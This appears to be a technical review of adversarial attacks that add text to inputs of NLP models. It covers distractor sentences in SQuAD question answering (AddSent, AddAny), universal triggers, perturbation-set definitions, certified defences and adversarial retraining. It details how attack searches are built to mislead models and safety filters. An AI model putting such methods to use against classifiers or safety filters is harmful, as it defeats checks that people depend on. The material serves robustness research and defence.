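# Attacks on text models that add words: distractor sentences and universal triggers

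## Adding words and replacing words: two kinds of perturbation set

An adversarial attack on a language system is a deliberate change to an input text that leads the system to a wrong output. Some attacks replace words, as when a spammer rewords a message until a filter lets it through. Others add words and leave the original text unchanged, as when the publisher of a fake news story adds a sentence so that a classifier rates the story as legitimate.

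Two papers set the pattern for attacks that add words. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a misleading sentence to the end of a paragraph, and question-answering systems picked their answers from it. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found short phrases, called universal triggers, that cause the same error on most inputs. Defences designed for replaced words mostly do not work against these attacks, because an attacker who adds words can choose from a different set of altered texts than one who replaces them.

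### From text to loss

A text classifier first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. It then looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. Words used in similar ways tend to have nearby embeddings. The classifier uses the sequence of embeddings to compute a score for each class, such as positive or negative for a film review, and outputs the class with the highest score.

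A loss is a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on an example whose correct label is known. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.1 gives about 2.3. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to make the average loss small.

A low average is little comfort against an attacker, who looks for the exceptions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore replaced the loss on each example with the worst loss that an attacker could cause near it. For a text P with correct label y, their objective becomes

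$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(P,y)}\Big[\max_{P' \in B(P)} L(\theta, P', y)\Big]$$

In this expression, B(P) is the perturbation set, which contains every altered version of P that the attacker may produce. The maximum is the loss on the worst of these versions, which the attacker tries to find. The expectation averages that worst loss over texts, and the defender tries to choose the θ that minimizes the average. Adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs with their correct labels, tries to solve the whole problem approximately.

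Mądry and colleagues wrote the formula for images, where the attacker adds a little numerical noise to each pixel. Text has no equivalent of a little noise, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "superb" to "dull". The attacker has to choose from a discrete set, B(P), and someone has to define what it contains. If the loss is small for every member of B(P), no attack inside B(P) can succeed on P, but attacks outside it may still succeed.

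### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to each embedding would affect the loss and so which tokens are worth trying. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. There are also levels of access in between. Jia and Liang ran one attack with no access to the model, one that needed its answers to a handful of queries, and one that needed its probabilities over possible answers, which is still less access than gradients require. An attack built on the attacker's own model may also work on someone else's, which is called transfer.

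An attacker's access to the model affects results. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained a network that kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against weaker black-box and transfer attacks. But access only changes how well the attacker can search B(P), not what B(P) contains, so a proof that covers the whole set also holds against an attacker with full access.

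### Four sets, one sentence

Take the review "The acting in this film is superb." An attacker who replaces words works from lists. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Liang is again among the authors), gave each position i a list S(P, i) of permitted words, which always includes the original one. The substitution ball is every text that takes one word from each list:

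$$B_{\text{sub}}(P) = \{\,P' : p'_i \in S(P,i) \text{ for every } i\,\}$$

They built each word's list from up to eight of its nearest neighbours in a vector space that keeps antonyms far apart, and used a language model to screen out replacements that made the text too improbable. The list for "film" might contain "movie" and "picture". Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, used a variant in which the attacker may replace at most R words.

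An additive set keeps every original word, in order, and adds new tokens up to a length limit l. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, defined three of them, writing + for joining texts end to end, α for a block of added tokens and τ for a single one:

$$\text{Suffix}(P,l) = \{\,P + \alpha : |\alpha| \le l\,\}$$

$$\text{Insertion}(P,l) = \{\,P_1 + \alpha + P_2 : P_1 + P_2 = P,\ |\alpha| \le l\,\}$$

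$$\text{Infusion}(P,l) = \{\,P_1 + \tau_1 + P_2 + \dots + \tau_m + P_{m+1} : P_1 + \dots + P_{m+1} = P,\ m \le l\,\}$$

In a suffix attack, the new tokens come at the end of the text. In an insertion attack, they form one block that can go anywhere, including the front, where Wallace and colleagues put many of their triggers. In an infusion attack, they can be scattered throughout the text. Each of these perturbation sets contains the one before it. Kumar and colleagues knew of no published attack that needed to scatter tokens arbitrarily, but included infusion to show that their method could handle it.

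| Set | One altered version of the review | Size for a 20-word text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substitution ball, six choices per word | The acting in this movie is excellent. | 3.7 × 10^15 |
| Suffix, up to ten tokens | The acting in this film is superb. It opened on Friday. | about 10^47 |
| Insertion, up to ten tokens | The acting in this film shot in Rome is superb. | about 2 × 10^48 |
| Infusion, up to ten tokens | The lead acting in this Italian film is simply superb. | about 3 × 10^54 |

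The sizes take a line of arithmetic each. Twenty words with six choices apiece give 6^20 texts. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 give 50,000^10, or 9.8 × 10^46, and suffixes shorter than ten add almost nothing to that. An inserted block can go into any of 21 gaps, which multiplies the count by 21. For infusion, the attacker chooses which ten of the thirty final positions hold new tokens, and there are about 30 million ways to do so. (The insertion and infusion figures slightly overcount, since "very very good" can arise from "very good" in two ways.)

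*AdaptDel* (2025), a paper on provable robustness to edits, offers a notation that covers both families. For a subset o of the operations deletion, insertion and substitution, B_r(P; o) is the set of all texts that can be produced from P with at most r operations from o. If o contains only insertion, this is the infusion set with l = r. If o contains only substitution, every text in the set has the same length as P, but any token may replace any other, so the set is looser than a ball built from lists of similar words.

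With all three operations allowed, the count of edits is the Levenshtein distance. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) counts it in characters, which gives added text a much larger distance than counting in words would. The suffix "It opened on Friday." is four words but 21 characters, including the space before it. A character limit that allows several typing errors may therefore be too small for even one short added sentence.

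### Why structure matters more than size

The additive sets in the table are enormous, but their size can't be the main reason they are hard to defend against. By Jia and colleagues' count, film reviews in the IMDB collection have a median of 10^31 permitted substitutions, and the worst case has 10^271. The ten-token suffix set has 10^47 members regardless of the review, so the largest substitution set is more than 220 orders of magnitude larger. Yet Jia and colleagues could prove, for many reviews, that no permitted substitution changes the model's output.

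This was possible because replacing words never changes the length of the text. The seventh word of the altered text always corresponds to the seventh word of the original, and it must come from a short list of allowed words. The embeddings of a few near-synonyms span a fairly narrow range of values. The defender can compute that range separately for each position, without checking every combination of replacements.

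An added position has no such list. It can hold any of the 50,000 tokens, so its possible embeddings span the whole vocabulary. Unless the new words come at the end, they also shift the words after them, so the defender no longer knows which original word is at which position.

Every text in an additive set contains the whole original text P as a subsequence, whereas a substitution attack may replace almost every word of P. Deleting the added tokens, of which there are at most l, therefore recovers P exactly, and several of the certificates for added text published since 2023 build on deletion.

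The two kinds of set also have only one text in common, P itself. Every text in the substitution ball has exactly as many tokens as P, while every text in an additive set has more, unless the attacker added nothing. The definitions therefore allow a model to be correct on every text in one set and wrong on every altered text in the other. Experiments are needed to show whether real models behave anything like this.

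### When an addition keeps the label

In the worst-case objective, the attacker may change P to P′, but y stays the same inside the maximum. This makes sense only if y is still the correct label of P′.

Substitution lists are meant to exclude words that would change the correct label. The definition of an infusion set has no such safeguard. For example, adding one token to the example review gives "The acting in this film is not superb," which belongs to the review's infusion set. A classifier that correctly labels this sentence negative would receive a high loss under the formula, so training against the raw set would push the model to ignore the word "not".

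Whether added words should change a text's label depends on what they mean. An irrelevant fact usually leaves the label alone, while a negation, a contradiction or a sentiment word may change it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested sentiment classifiers with both kinds of addition, using tweets to airlines. A random web address or user handle at the end of a tweet should not change the prediction, but the five systems tested failed on between 7.4% and 24.8% of such cases. Adding a negative sentence such as "You are lame." should not make the prediction more positive, but Google's commercial service scored tweets as clearly more positive in 34.6% of these cases.

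Which additions leave the correct answer unchanged also depends on the task. For questions about a paragraph, Jia and Liang required only that the new sentence not contradict the correct answer, and they avoided the middle of the paragraph, where a new sentence can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. Avoiding contradiction is not enough for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise makes a hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. If an attacker adds an unrelated claim to the hypothesis, the premise may no longer support the whole hypothesis, which changes the correct label even though the added claim contradicts neither the premise nor the original hypothesis.

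Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, avoided this problem with elementary logic. Joining a statement by "and" to something that is always true leaves its truth value unchanged, so adding a tautology to either side preserves the relation. Adding "and false is not true", which contains the word "not" but doesn't affect the correct label, lowered the accuracy of the best of their six systems from 74.2% to 39.5%, with random guessing at 33%. People handled similar additions well. On two sister tests that used the tautology "and true is true", their labels agreed with the original ones 91% and 85% of the time, close to the usual level of agreement for ordinary examples.

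An additive set thus needs a validity rule as well as a length limit, so P′ counts only if its correct label is still y. A program that could check this perfectly would itself be a perfect classifier, so researchers use approximate checks. Wallace and colleagues used a published word list to bar sentiment words from their sentiment triggers, because a changed prediction after adding "amazing" to a bad review would not show that the model had made a mistake. Such a list is easy to apply, but it has to fit the task. A ban on "not", for example, would also exclude harmless additions such as Naik and colleagues' tautology.

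In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) show how much the rule can matter. They searched for single words that, placed in front of a factual claim, would mislead a model that checks claims against evidence. Of the 18 strongest words they found, 8 were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody". When they searched for words that would make the model call supported claims refuted, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) on those claims fell from 0.938 to 0.060. But adding a word like "none" can turn a supported claim into one that the evidence actually refutes.

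Atanasova and colleagues then changed the search to also favour words that kept the claim's meaning close to the original, as judged by a second model. Only one negation remained among the top 18, and the score fell only to 0.702. Some of the earlier attack's apparent success was probably the model correctly answering claims whose meaning had changed. The extra condition also makes the search harder, so invalid examples may not explain the whole difference between the scores.

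For filters that screen requests to a chat model, Kumar and colleagues treat a harmful request, by convention, as harmful whatever anyone adds to it. This is stricter than ordinary meaning, since added words can turn a request into a quotation or a warning, but it removes the need to judge each addition. They offer no matching guarantee for harmless requests, arguing that few users would want to disguise a harmless request as a harmful one.

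## 2017: distractor sentences in reading comprehension

In 2017, computer systems seemed close to matching people at answering questions about a text. The usual test was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which has 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a span of consecutive words in the paragraph, so a system only has to choose where the answer starts and ends. The best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2. Jia and Liang doubted that the systems understood as much as these scores suggested.

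A SQuAD paragraph about the Super Bowl mentions that John Elway won the game at age 38. A system called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway" to the question "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." to the end of the paragraph. The new sentence describes a different person, number and game, but BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

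### F1 and the rule for added sentences

SQuAD's main score, F1, gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. Precision, P, is the share of words in the system's answer that also occur in the correct answer. Recall, R, is the share of words in the correct answer that the system included. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the system chooses "quarterback John Elway", then precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. If it chooses "Jeff Dean", F1 is 0. Researchers average F1 over all questions and usually multiply by 100. Some also report exact match, the percentage of answers that are identical to a correct one. Exact match is never higher than F1.

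Jia and Liang kept this score but changed the inputs. Their concatenative adversary turns an example (p, q, a), made up of a paragraph, a question and an answer, into (p + s, q, a), where s is a new sentence at the end. For a system f and a test set D, the adversarial score is

$$\text{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} F_1\big(a,\; f(p+s,\,q)\big)$$

The adversary chooses s separately for each example, so this is a per-input attack. The altered paragraphs belong to the suffix set. The validity rule, which Jia and Liang call compatibility, is that s must not contradict a. Jia and Liang put s at the end of the paragraph rather than the front because readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic.

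### AddSent: a distractor in four steps

A useful distractor must resemble an answer to the question without being one. Jia and Liang's main method, AddSent, starts from the question. Their example is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

The first step changes the question's meaning. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary of relations between words. It replaces each name or number with the word of the same part of speech that has the nearest word vector. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" A statement that answers this new question shouldn't contradict the answer to the old one. If the program finds nothing to replace, it leaves the example unchanged.

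Next, the program picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types of answer, such as person or date, and chose by hand one fake answer for each type. The correct answer in the example is a proper noun that the software didn't recognise as any particular kind of name, so the program uses the fake answer for that type, "Central Park".

In the third step, about 50 handwritten grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." These statements are often ungrammatical, so in the fourth step, five paid online workers each correct the sentence independently. Three others then remove any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible, leaving at most five approved sentences.

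AddSent then tries every approved sentence on the system being tested, using at most five queries per question, and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If no sentence passes the workers' checks, the example again stays unchanged, so the reported scores include some questions that AddSent never attacked.

AddOneSent skips the selection and adds one approved sentence at random. It needs no access to the system at all.

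### AddAny and AddCommon: searching for words

AddAny drops the requirement that the added text make sense. It adds ten words, which start as a random choice from the 1,000 most common words in a standard collection of English texts. The search then visits the ten positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 randomly chosen common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that most lowers

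$$\sum_{a'} P(a' \mid p+s,\, q)\; F_1(a, a')$$

This is the system's average F1 score if it draws its answer a′ at random from its own probabilities. The search uses this score rather than the F1 of the top answer because most single-word changes leave the top answer the same, while the probabilities can show the attacker whether a change helped. The search doesn't need gradients, which Wallace and colleagues later used to find universal triggers for SQuAD.

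The search makes up to six passes over the ten positions and stops as soon as the system's top answer scores zero. If the first three passes fail, it adds four more random sequences and works on all five together. For a question with ten different words, each pass over one sequence takes about 300 queries, so a full search takes about 5,400. Because the search needs so many queries, Jia and Liang ran their experiments on 1,000 randomly chosen questions.

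AddCommon runs the same search but leaves out the question's words, which are an obvious way to draw a system to the added text. Jia and Liang wanted to know whether they could distract a system without them.

### What the attacks did to the scores

Jia and Liang developed the attacks on two designs, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, each in a single version and an ensemble version that combines several trained copies. The table gives the average over these four systems. (The AddOneSent average follows from the four individual scores.)

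| Attack | Added text | Access needed | Average F1, four systems | Human F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | None | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence at random | None | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | The worst of up to five approved sentences | A few answers | 31.3 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Thousands of queries, with probabilities | 46.1 | Not tested |
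| AddAny | Ten words, including words from the question | Thousands of queries, with probabilities | 6.7 | Not tested |

Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve other published systems that they had not used during development. Over all sixteen systems, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The systems with the best ordinary scores did not always score best under attack. One ensemble, SEDT, fell from 80.1 to 35.0, while the Dynamic Chunk Reader, which started at only 69.3, fell to 37.8. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader had the highest scores on AddSent, at 46.2 and 46.6. Jia and Liang suggest that its extra step for relating distant parts of a paragraph helped it gather all the evidence for the correct answer, but they did not test this explanation.

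AddSent chooses from at most five sentences in an astronomically large suffix set, which was enough to halve the average score. A more thorough search might find more damaging additions, so the results are upper limits on these systems' accuracy over the whole suffix set.

### Comparing people with machines

Jia and Liang showed each original and altered paragraph to three online workers and took the majority answer. The human score fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent, so the distractors seem to have fooled people too.

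Most of this loss probably comes from AddSent counting only the worst answer to each question. A question with five approved sentences goes to five groups of three people. If each group independently had a 7% chance of a careless mistake, at least one of the five would make one 30% of the time, even if they all saw the same original paragraph. A computer system normally gives the same answer to the same input, so repetition alone can't lower its score.

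AddOneSent is a fairer comparison because each person or system gets one attempt at one altered paragraph. People lost only 3.4 points on it, while the sixteen systems lost almost 29 on average, falling to 46.6. The systems therefore lost more than eight times as much as people, compared with three times as much under AddSent.

The workers' mistakes also differed from the systems'. When workers answered a question correctly at first but wrongly under AddSent, they took the wrong answer from the added sentence in 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the four main systems.

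Jia and Liang also checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures by hand for mistakes in the distractors. Only one distractor arguably answered the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven others had small grammatical errors. Jia and Liang found no contradictions in 100 AddAny failures, although that search does not prevent them.

### Which questions went wrong

The distractors changed a name in 75 of the 100 AddSent failures checked, changed a number or date in 17, and replaced a word with its antonym in 33. Some made more than one of these changes. Some distractors were unconvincing. For example, one question asked how Kenya curbs corruption, and the system answered "corruption" after the sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption," as rewritten by a worker, was added.

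Systems did better when the paragraph repeated part of the question word for word. Among questions where the BiDAF ensemble kept its correct answer, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those where it failed. An exact match probably gives the real evidence an advantage over a distractor, which contains altered words.

The attack also fooled the ensemble less often on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the ensemble's successes and 11.8% of its failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, and in a short question a single change can make the distractor irrelevant, whereas a long question has many other words that still match the distractor.

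BiDAF predicts the start and end of an answer independently, so an answer could start in the original text and end in the added sentence. In 5.0% of the single version's failures, the answer was more than 29 words long, longer than any correct answer in SQuAD's development set.

### Transfer between systems

Jia and Liang took the paragraphs they had altered to fool one of the four systems and tested the other three on them. The systems averaged 31.3 on AddSent examples built against them and 36.1 on examples built against another system. Both averages are below the 43.4 for AddOneSent, which picks a sentence at random, so a sentence that fools one system is more likely than a randomly chosen one to fool another.

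AddAny transferred much less well. Systems averaged 6.7 on examples built against them and 51.0 on examples built against other systems. The second average is still almost 25 points below the ordinary score, so the gibberish also lowered scores on systems it wasn't built against, but most of its effect depended on the system that had guided the search. Transfer was best between two versions of the same design, with examples built against the BiDAF ensemble lowering the single BiDAF's score to 25.0.

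### Is the problem overstability?

Jia and Liang attributed the errors to overstability, a model's failure to react to a change of wording that changes the meaning. By their account, a reading system treats "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as if it were "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880". They contrasted this with oversensitivity, the weakness behind attacks on image classifiers, which give different labels to two pictures that look identical to people.

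At the level of the whole paragraph, however, the system is too sensitive. Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023), in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, give three conditions under which an edit e to a text t misleads a model. Here M(t, q) is the model's answer to question q and A(t, q) is the correct one:

$$M(t,q)=A(t,q), \qquad A(e(t),q)=A(t,q), \qquad M(e(t),q)\neq A(e(t),q)$$

When an AddSent attack succeeds on a question the model had answered correctly, the model changes its answer even though the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. The same is true of a successful attack on an image classifier.

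The two descriptions are compatible because they involve different comparisons. The paragraph-level description is about the text before and after the addition, and only restates that the attack worked. Overstability is about how the added sentence compares with one that would really answer the question. It is a possible explanation for why the attack worked, so it needs its own evidence.

On AddSent, the systems took almost all their wrong answers from the added sentence, and they failed more often on long questions, where the distractor shares more words with the question. SQuAD may encourage this behaviour. Every SQuAD paragraph contains an answer, so a system can do well in training by choosing the phrase of the right type that best matches the question, without learning to reject a close match.

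AddCommon is harder to explain this way. None of its ten words are chosen from the question, and they don't form a statement, so the system has no similar fact to mistake for the right one. The average score still fell to 46.1. AddAny's additions contain words from the question, but they are also meaningless and lose most of their effect on other systems. A reader who understood the original evidence should ignore such text, so these results look more like the oversensitivity of image classifiers.

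A direct test of overstability would change the meaning of the sentence that contains the answer and check whether the system's answer changes. Jia and Liang proposed such a test for machine translation, using changes to the source text's meaning that leave the system's translation the same, but their experiments only added text. Overstability is therefore a good explanation of AddSent but probably not of all four attacks.

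### Scores since 2017

None of the sixteen systems was a pretrained transformer, the kind of model that soon replaced them. A transformer relates every word of a text to every other, and it learns a good deal about language from pretraining on large amounts of ordinary text, before any training on SQuAD.

Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, tested large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. Their exact-match scores fell from 82.5–85.8 on ordinary SQuAD to 55.9–61.6 under AddSent, a relative loss of 28% to 32%. A Match-LSTM system lost 59% in the same experiments. In one example, a distractor claimed that "Stark Industries" had taken over a company with a name loosely like Edison Machine Works. All three models wrongly answered "Stark Industries" instead of General Electric, and RoBERTa gave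 that answer a probability of 99.9%.

The same models lost only about two points under AddCommon and between 6 and 11 under AddAny. Aspillaga and colleagues used word sequences from searches against the 2017 systems, so the small losses confirm that such sequences transfer badly but don't show what a new search against a transformer would find.

F1 scores on the two sentence-based tests vary widely between papers, even for the same family of models. *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020) gives BERT 39.2 under AddSent, hardly better than the 2017 average. *QAInfomax* (2019) gives the smaller version, BERT-base, 51.0, and *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) gives it 65.7. The papers may have trained the models differently, and may also have scored AddSent differently. For example, averaging over all the approved sentences would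 give a higher score than keeping only the worst answer.

Later models have done better. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) reports 72.3 for RoBERTa-large under AddSent. (The paper labels this figure exact match and a lower one F1, but F1 can't be lower than exact match.) *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) reports 71.0 under AddOneSent for the pretrained model ELECTRA-Small, 15 points above the best system of 2017. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) trained 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters on SQuAD, the best of which scored 84.1 under AddSent.

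| Model | Source | SQuAD F1 | AddSent F1 | AddOneSent F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of sixteen systems, 2017 | Jia and Liang | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| Mnemonic Reader, best of the sixteen | Jia and Liang | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| BERT | *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* | 87.8 | 39.2 | 52.6 |
| BERT-base | *QAInfomax* | – | 51.0 | 63.4 |
| BERT-base | Wu, Liu and colleagues | – | 65.7 | 74.3 |
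| ELECTRA-Small | *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* | 86 | – | 71.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* | – | 72.3 | 79.3 |
| DeBERTa-large | Wu, Liu and colleagues | – | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| Best of 19 trained models | Gupta and colleagues | 93.8 | 84.1 | 85.0 |

Comparisons within a single paper are safer than comparisons between rows. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested BERT-base and DeBERTa-large in the same way, and the larger, newer model scored almost 21 points higher under AddSent, so the improvement is real. However, the best result in Gupta and colleagues' experiments is still 9.7 points below the ordinary SQuAD score, while people lost 3.4 points on AddOneSent.

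These scores are for models trained specifically on SQuAD. The closest evidence for general-purpose language models comes from new distractors. Levy and colleagues had GPT-4 write a sentence answering a question similar to the original, often extend it, and place it at the start or end of the paragraph. GPT-4 also inserted words between the correct answer and nearby question words, and rewrote text around the answer. At most steps, the researchers kept the version that most misled GPT-3.5, an older model. On 247 SQuAD examples that passed a manual check, scores fell from 80.5 to 44.0 for GPT-3.5, from 91.5 to 76.7 for Google's PaLM 2, and from 87.4 to 69.8 for GPT-4.

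These examples rewrite existing text as well as adding to it, so the scores don't measure the effect of distractors alone. A control experiment helps a little to separate the effects. When GPT-4 extended the paragraph without regard to the question and rephrased the sentence containing the answer, its score fell to 79.2. Edits with no deliberate distractor thus account for 8 of the 18 points that GPT-4 lost. Levy and colleagues also report that GPT-4 took its wrong answer from the distractor in 16.7% of cases, but they don't make clear whether this is a share of all examples or only of the errors. Most of GPT-4's errors resemble those of 2017 in the first case, but few do in the second.

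*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) added misleading paragraphs to questions that require combining several facts. Four such paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 score by 14 points. GPT-4 had helped to write the test, so in both experiments a model was misled by its own text.

These language models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but testing them with AddSent would raise new problems. Chat models tend to answer in full sentences, and F1 penalises the extra words. In *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026) tested language models on SQuAD paragraphs that Wikipedia's editors had revised. To avoid this penalty, they counted a response as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere. That rule suits revised paragraphs but is too generous for distractors, because a response naming both John Elway and Jeff Dean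 would pass. Jia and Liang's sentences have also been public since 2017, so a current model may have seen them in training, and a fair test would need new ones.

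## 2017–2018: retraining on distractors and why it overfits

If distractor sentences fool a reading system because its training data contained none, the obvious remedy is to add some. Jia and Liang tried this adversarial training on BiDAF. Paying workers to correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much, so they ran only the automatic steps of AddSent and kept the raw, often ungrammatical sentences. They trained one copy of BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples together, and another on the original examples alone for comparison.

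The retrained system scored 70.4 F1 on AddSent, while the comparison system scored 34.8. On ordinary questions the scores were 75.1 and 75.8, so retraining appeared to have almost solved the problem.

Jia and Liang then tested AddSentMod, a version of the attack with two small changes. It puts the distractor at the beginning of the paragraph and changes the fake answer for each answer type, so a question about a person gets "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". Neither change makes the distractor more convincing, and the comparison system scored about the same as before, 34.3. The retrained system scored 39.2. Retraining had raised the score by 35.6 points on AddSent, but it raised it by only 4.9 on AddSentMod.

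### Two shortcuts

A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Jia and Liang suspected that BiDAF had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's fake answers. AddSent makes both shortcuts easy to learn because it always adds its sentence at the end and uses only 26 fake answers. A model that has learned those answers can reject "Jeff Dean" without using the rest of the sentence.

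However, BiDAF can't have learned only to ignore the last sentence. Half of its retraining examples were unaltered, and some of those have the correct answer in the last sentence. A system that always skipped that sentence would have lost more than 0.7 points on ordinary questions. BiDAF probably used other clues, such as the fake answer, as well as the sentence's position.

A model may learn a cruder rule when it trains only on attacked examples. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took systems already trained on SQuAD and continued training them on new data, which is called fine-tuning. With only 400 distractor examples, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap between its ordinary and adversarial scores, but its score on ordinary questions fell by about 7%. Liu and colleagues also suspected that the distractor's fixed position contributed to the result.

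They saw no such loss with the tautologies that Naik and colleagues had added to inference examples. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, one inference model closed over 90% of the gap on "and false is not true" and kept its accuracy on ordinary examples. But the added phrase is the same every time, so a model can learn to ignore those words without learning anything about negation.

### AddSentDiverse

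In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) tried to remove both shortcuts from the training data. Their method, AddSentDiverse, changes AddSent by inserting the distractor at a random position in the paragraph. It also uses as each fake answer a random correct answer of the same type from another SQuAD training question. Any place name that correctly answers one training question can then be the fake answer to another question about a place.

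They tested the method on a stronger version of BiDAF, which in January 2018 was the third-best single model on SQuAD's public ranking. Altered examples made up 20% of its training data. Two new attacks helped to tell the shortcuts apart. AddSentPrepend changes only the position of AddSent's sentence, moving it to the beginning, while AddSentRandom inserts it anywhere. For each question, all the attacks try several distractors and keep the one that produces the worst answer.

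| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | AddSentRandom | AddSentMod |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Without adversarial training, changing the distractor's position and fake answer made almost no difference. After training on AddSent, moving the distractor to the beginning lowered the model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1. Its better score on AddSentRandom may be partly due to chance, because a random position is sometimes the last one. If that happened one time in five, and the model otherwise did as badly as on AddSentPrepend, it would score 57.5, close to the actual 59.03. In 77% of its errors on AddSentRandom, the model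 took its answer from the inserted sentence.

The model trained on AddSentDiverse scored between 76.0 and 77.5 on all four attacks. It scored 2.6 points lower than the AddSent-trained model on AddSent, which is unsurprising, since it could no longer use the shortcuts that worked there.

### Position mattered more than the fake answers

Wang and Bansal also trained models on versions of AddSentDiverse that differed only in where the distractor went.

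| Distractor's position in training | F1 with distractor at the end | F1 with distractor at the beginning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sentence | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Third sentence | 75.47 | 72.79 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Sixth sentence | 77.73 | 64.42 |
| Last sentence | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

The models trained with the distractor always first or always last did well when the test put it in the same position and badly when the test put it in the opposite one. The model trained with it last scored almost the same as the model trained on ordinary AddSent, so varying the fake answers seems to help very little when the model can still recognize the distractor by its position.

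To predict such results, Wang and Bansal assumed that a system reading in both directions can count sentences from either end. Let X be the distractor's position from the front in the training data, and let Y be the number of sentences after it. In a paragraph of n sentences, the system's suspicion of sentence a is then

$$S_a = P(X = a) + P(Y = n-a)$$

Wang and Bansal call this a probability, but it can exceed 1, so it is better treated as a score. If the distractor was always last in training, P(Y = 0) is 1 and the last sentence is highly suspect. Random insertion makes all positions almost equally suspect. From this they predicted that a model trained with the distractor in third place would do slightly better when the test distractor came at the end, and that a model trained with it in sixth place would do much better, because SQuAD paragraphs are short. The differences were 2.7 and 13.3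 points.

A similar experiment on the fake answers found a smaller effect. A model trained with distractors in random positions but with AddSent's fixed list of fake answers scored 77.37 on AddSentPrepend. It scored almost four points lower, 73.65, on AddSentMod, whose fake answers were new to it. Varying the fake answers in training nearly closed this gap, with scores of 77.45 and 77.06.

### Antonyms and the remaining errors

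Random positions and varied answers do not help a model recognize that "foreign" and "domestic" are opposites. Word vectors also help little, because antonyms occur in similar contexts and often have similar vectors. Wang and Bansal therefore gave the model two more inputs for each word, which indicate whether the other text (the question or the paragraph) contains a WordNet synonym or antonym of that word. This change to the model is separate from AddSentDiverse, which changes only the training data.

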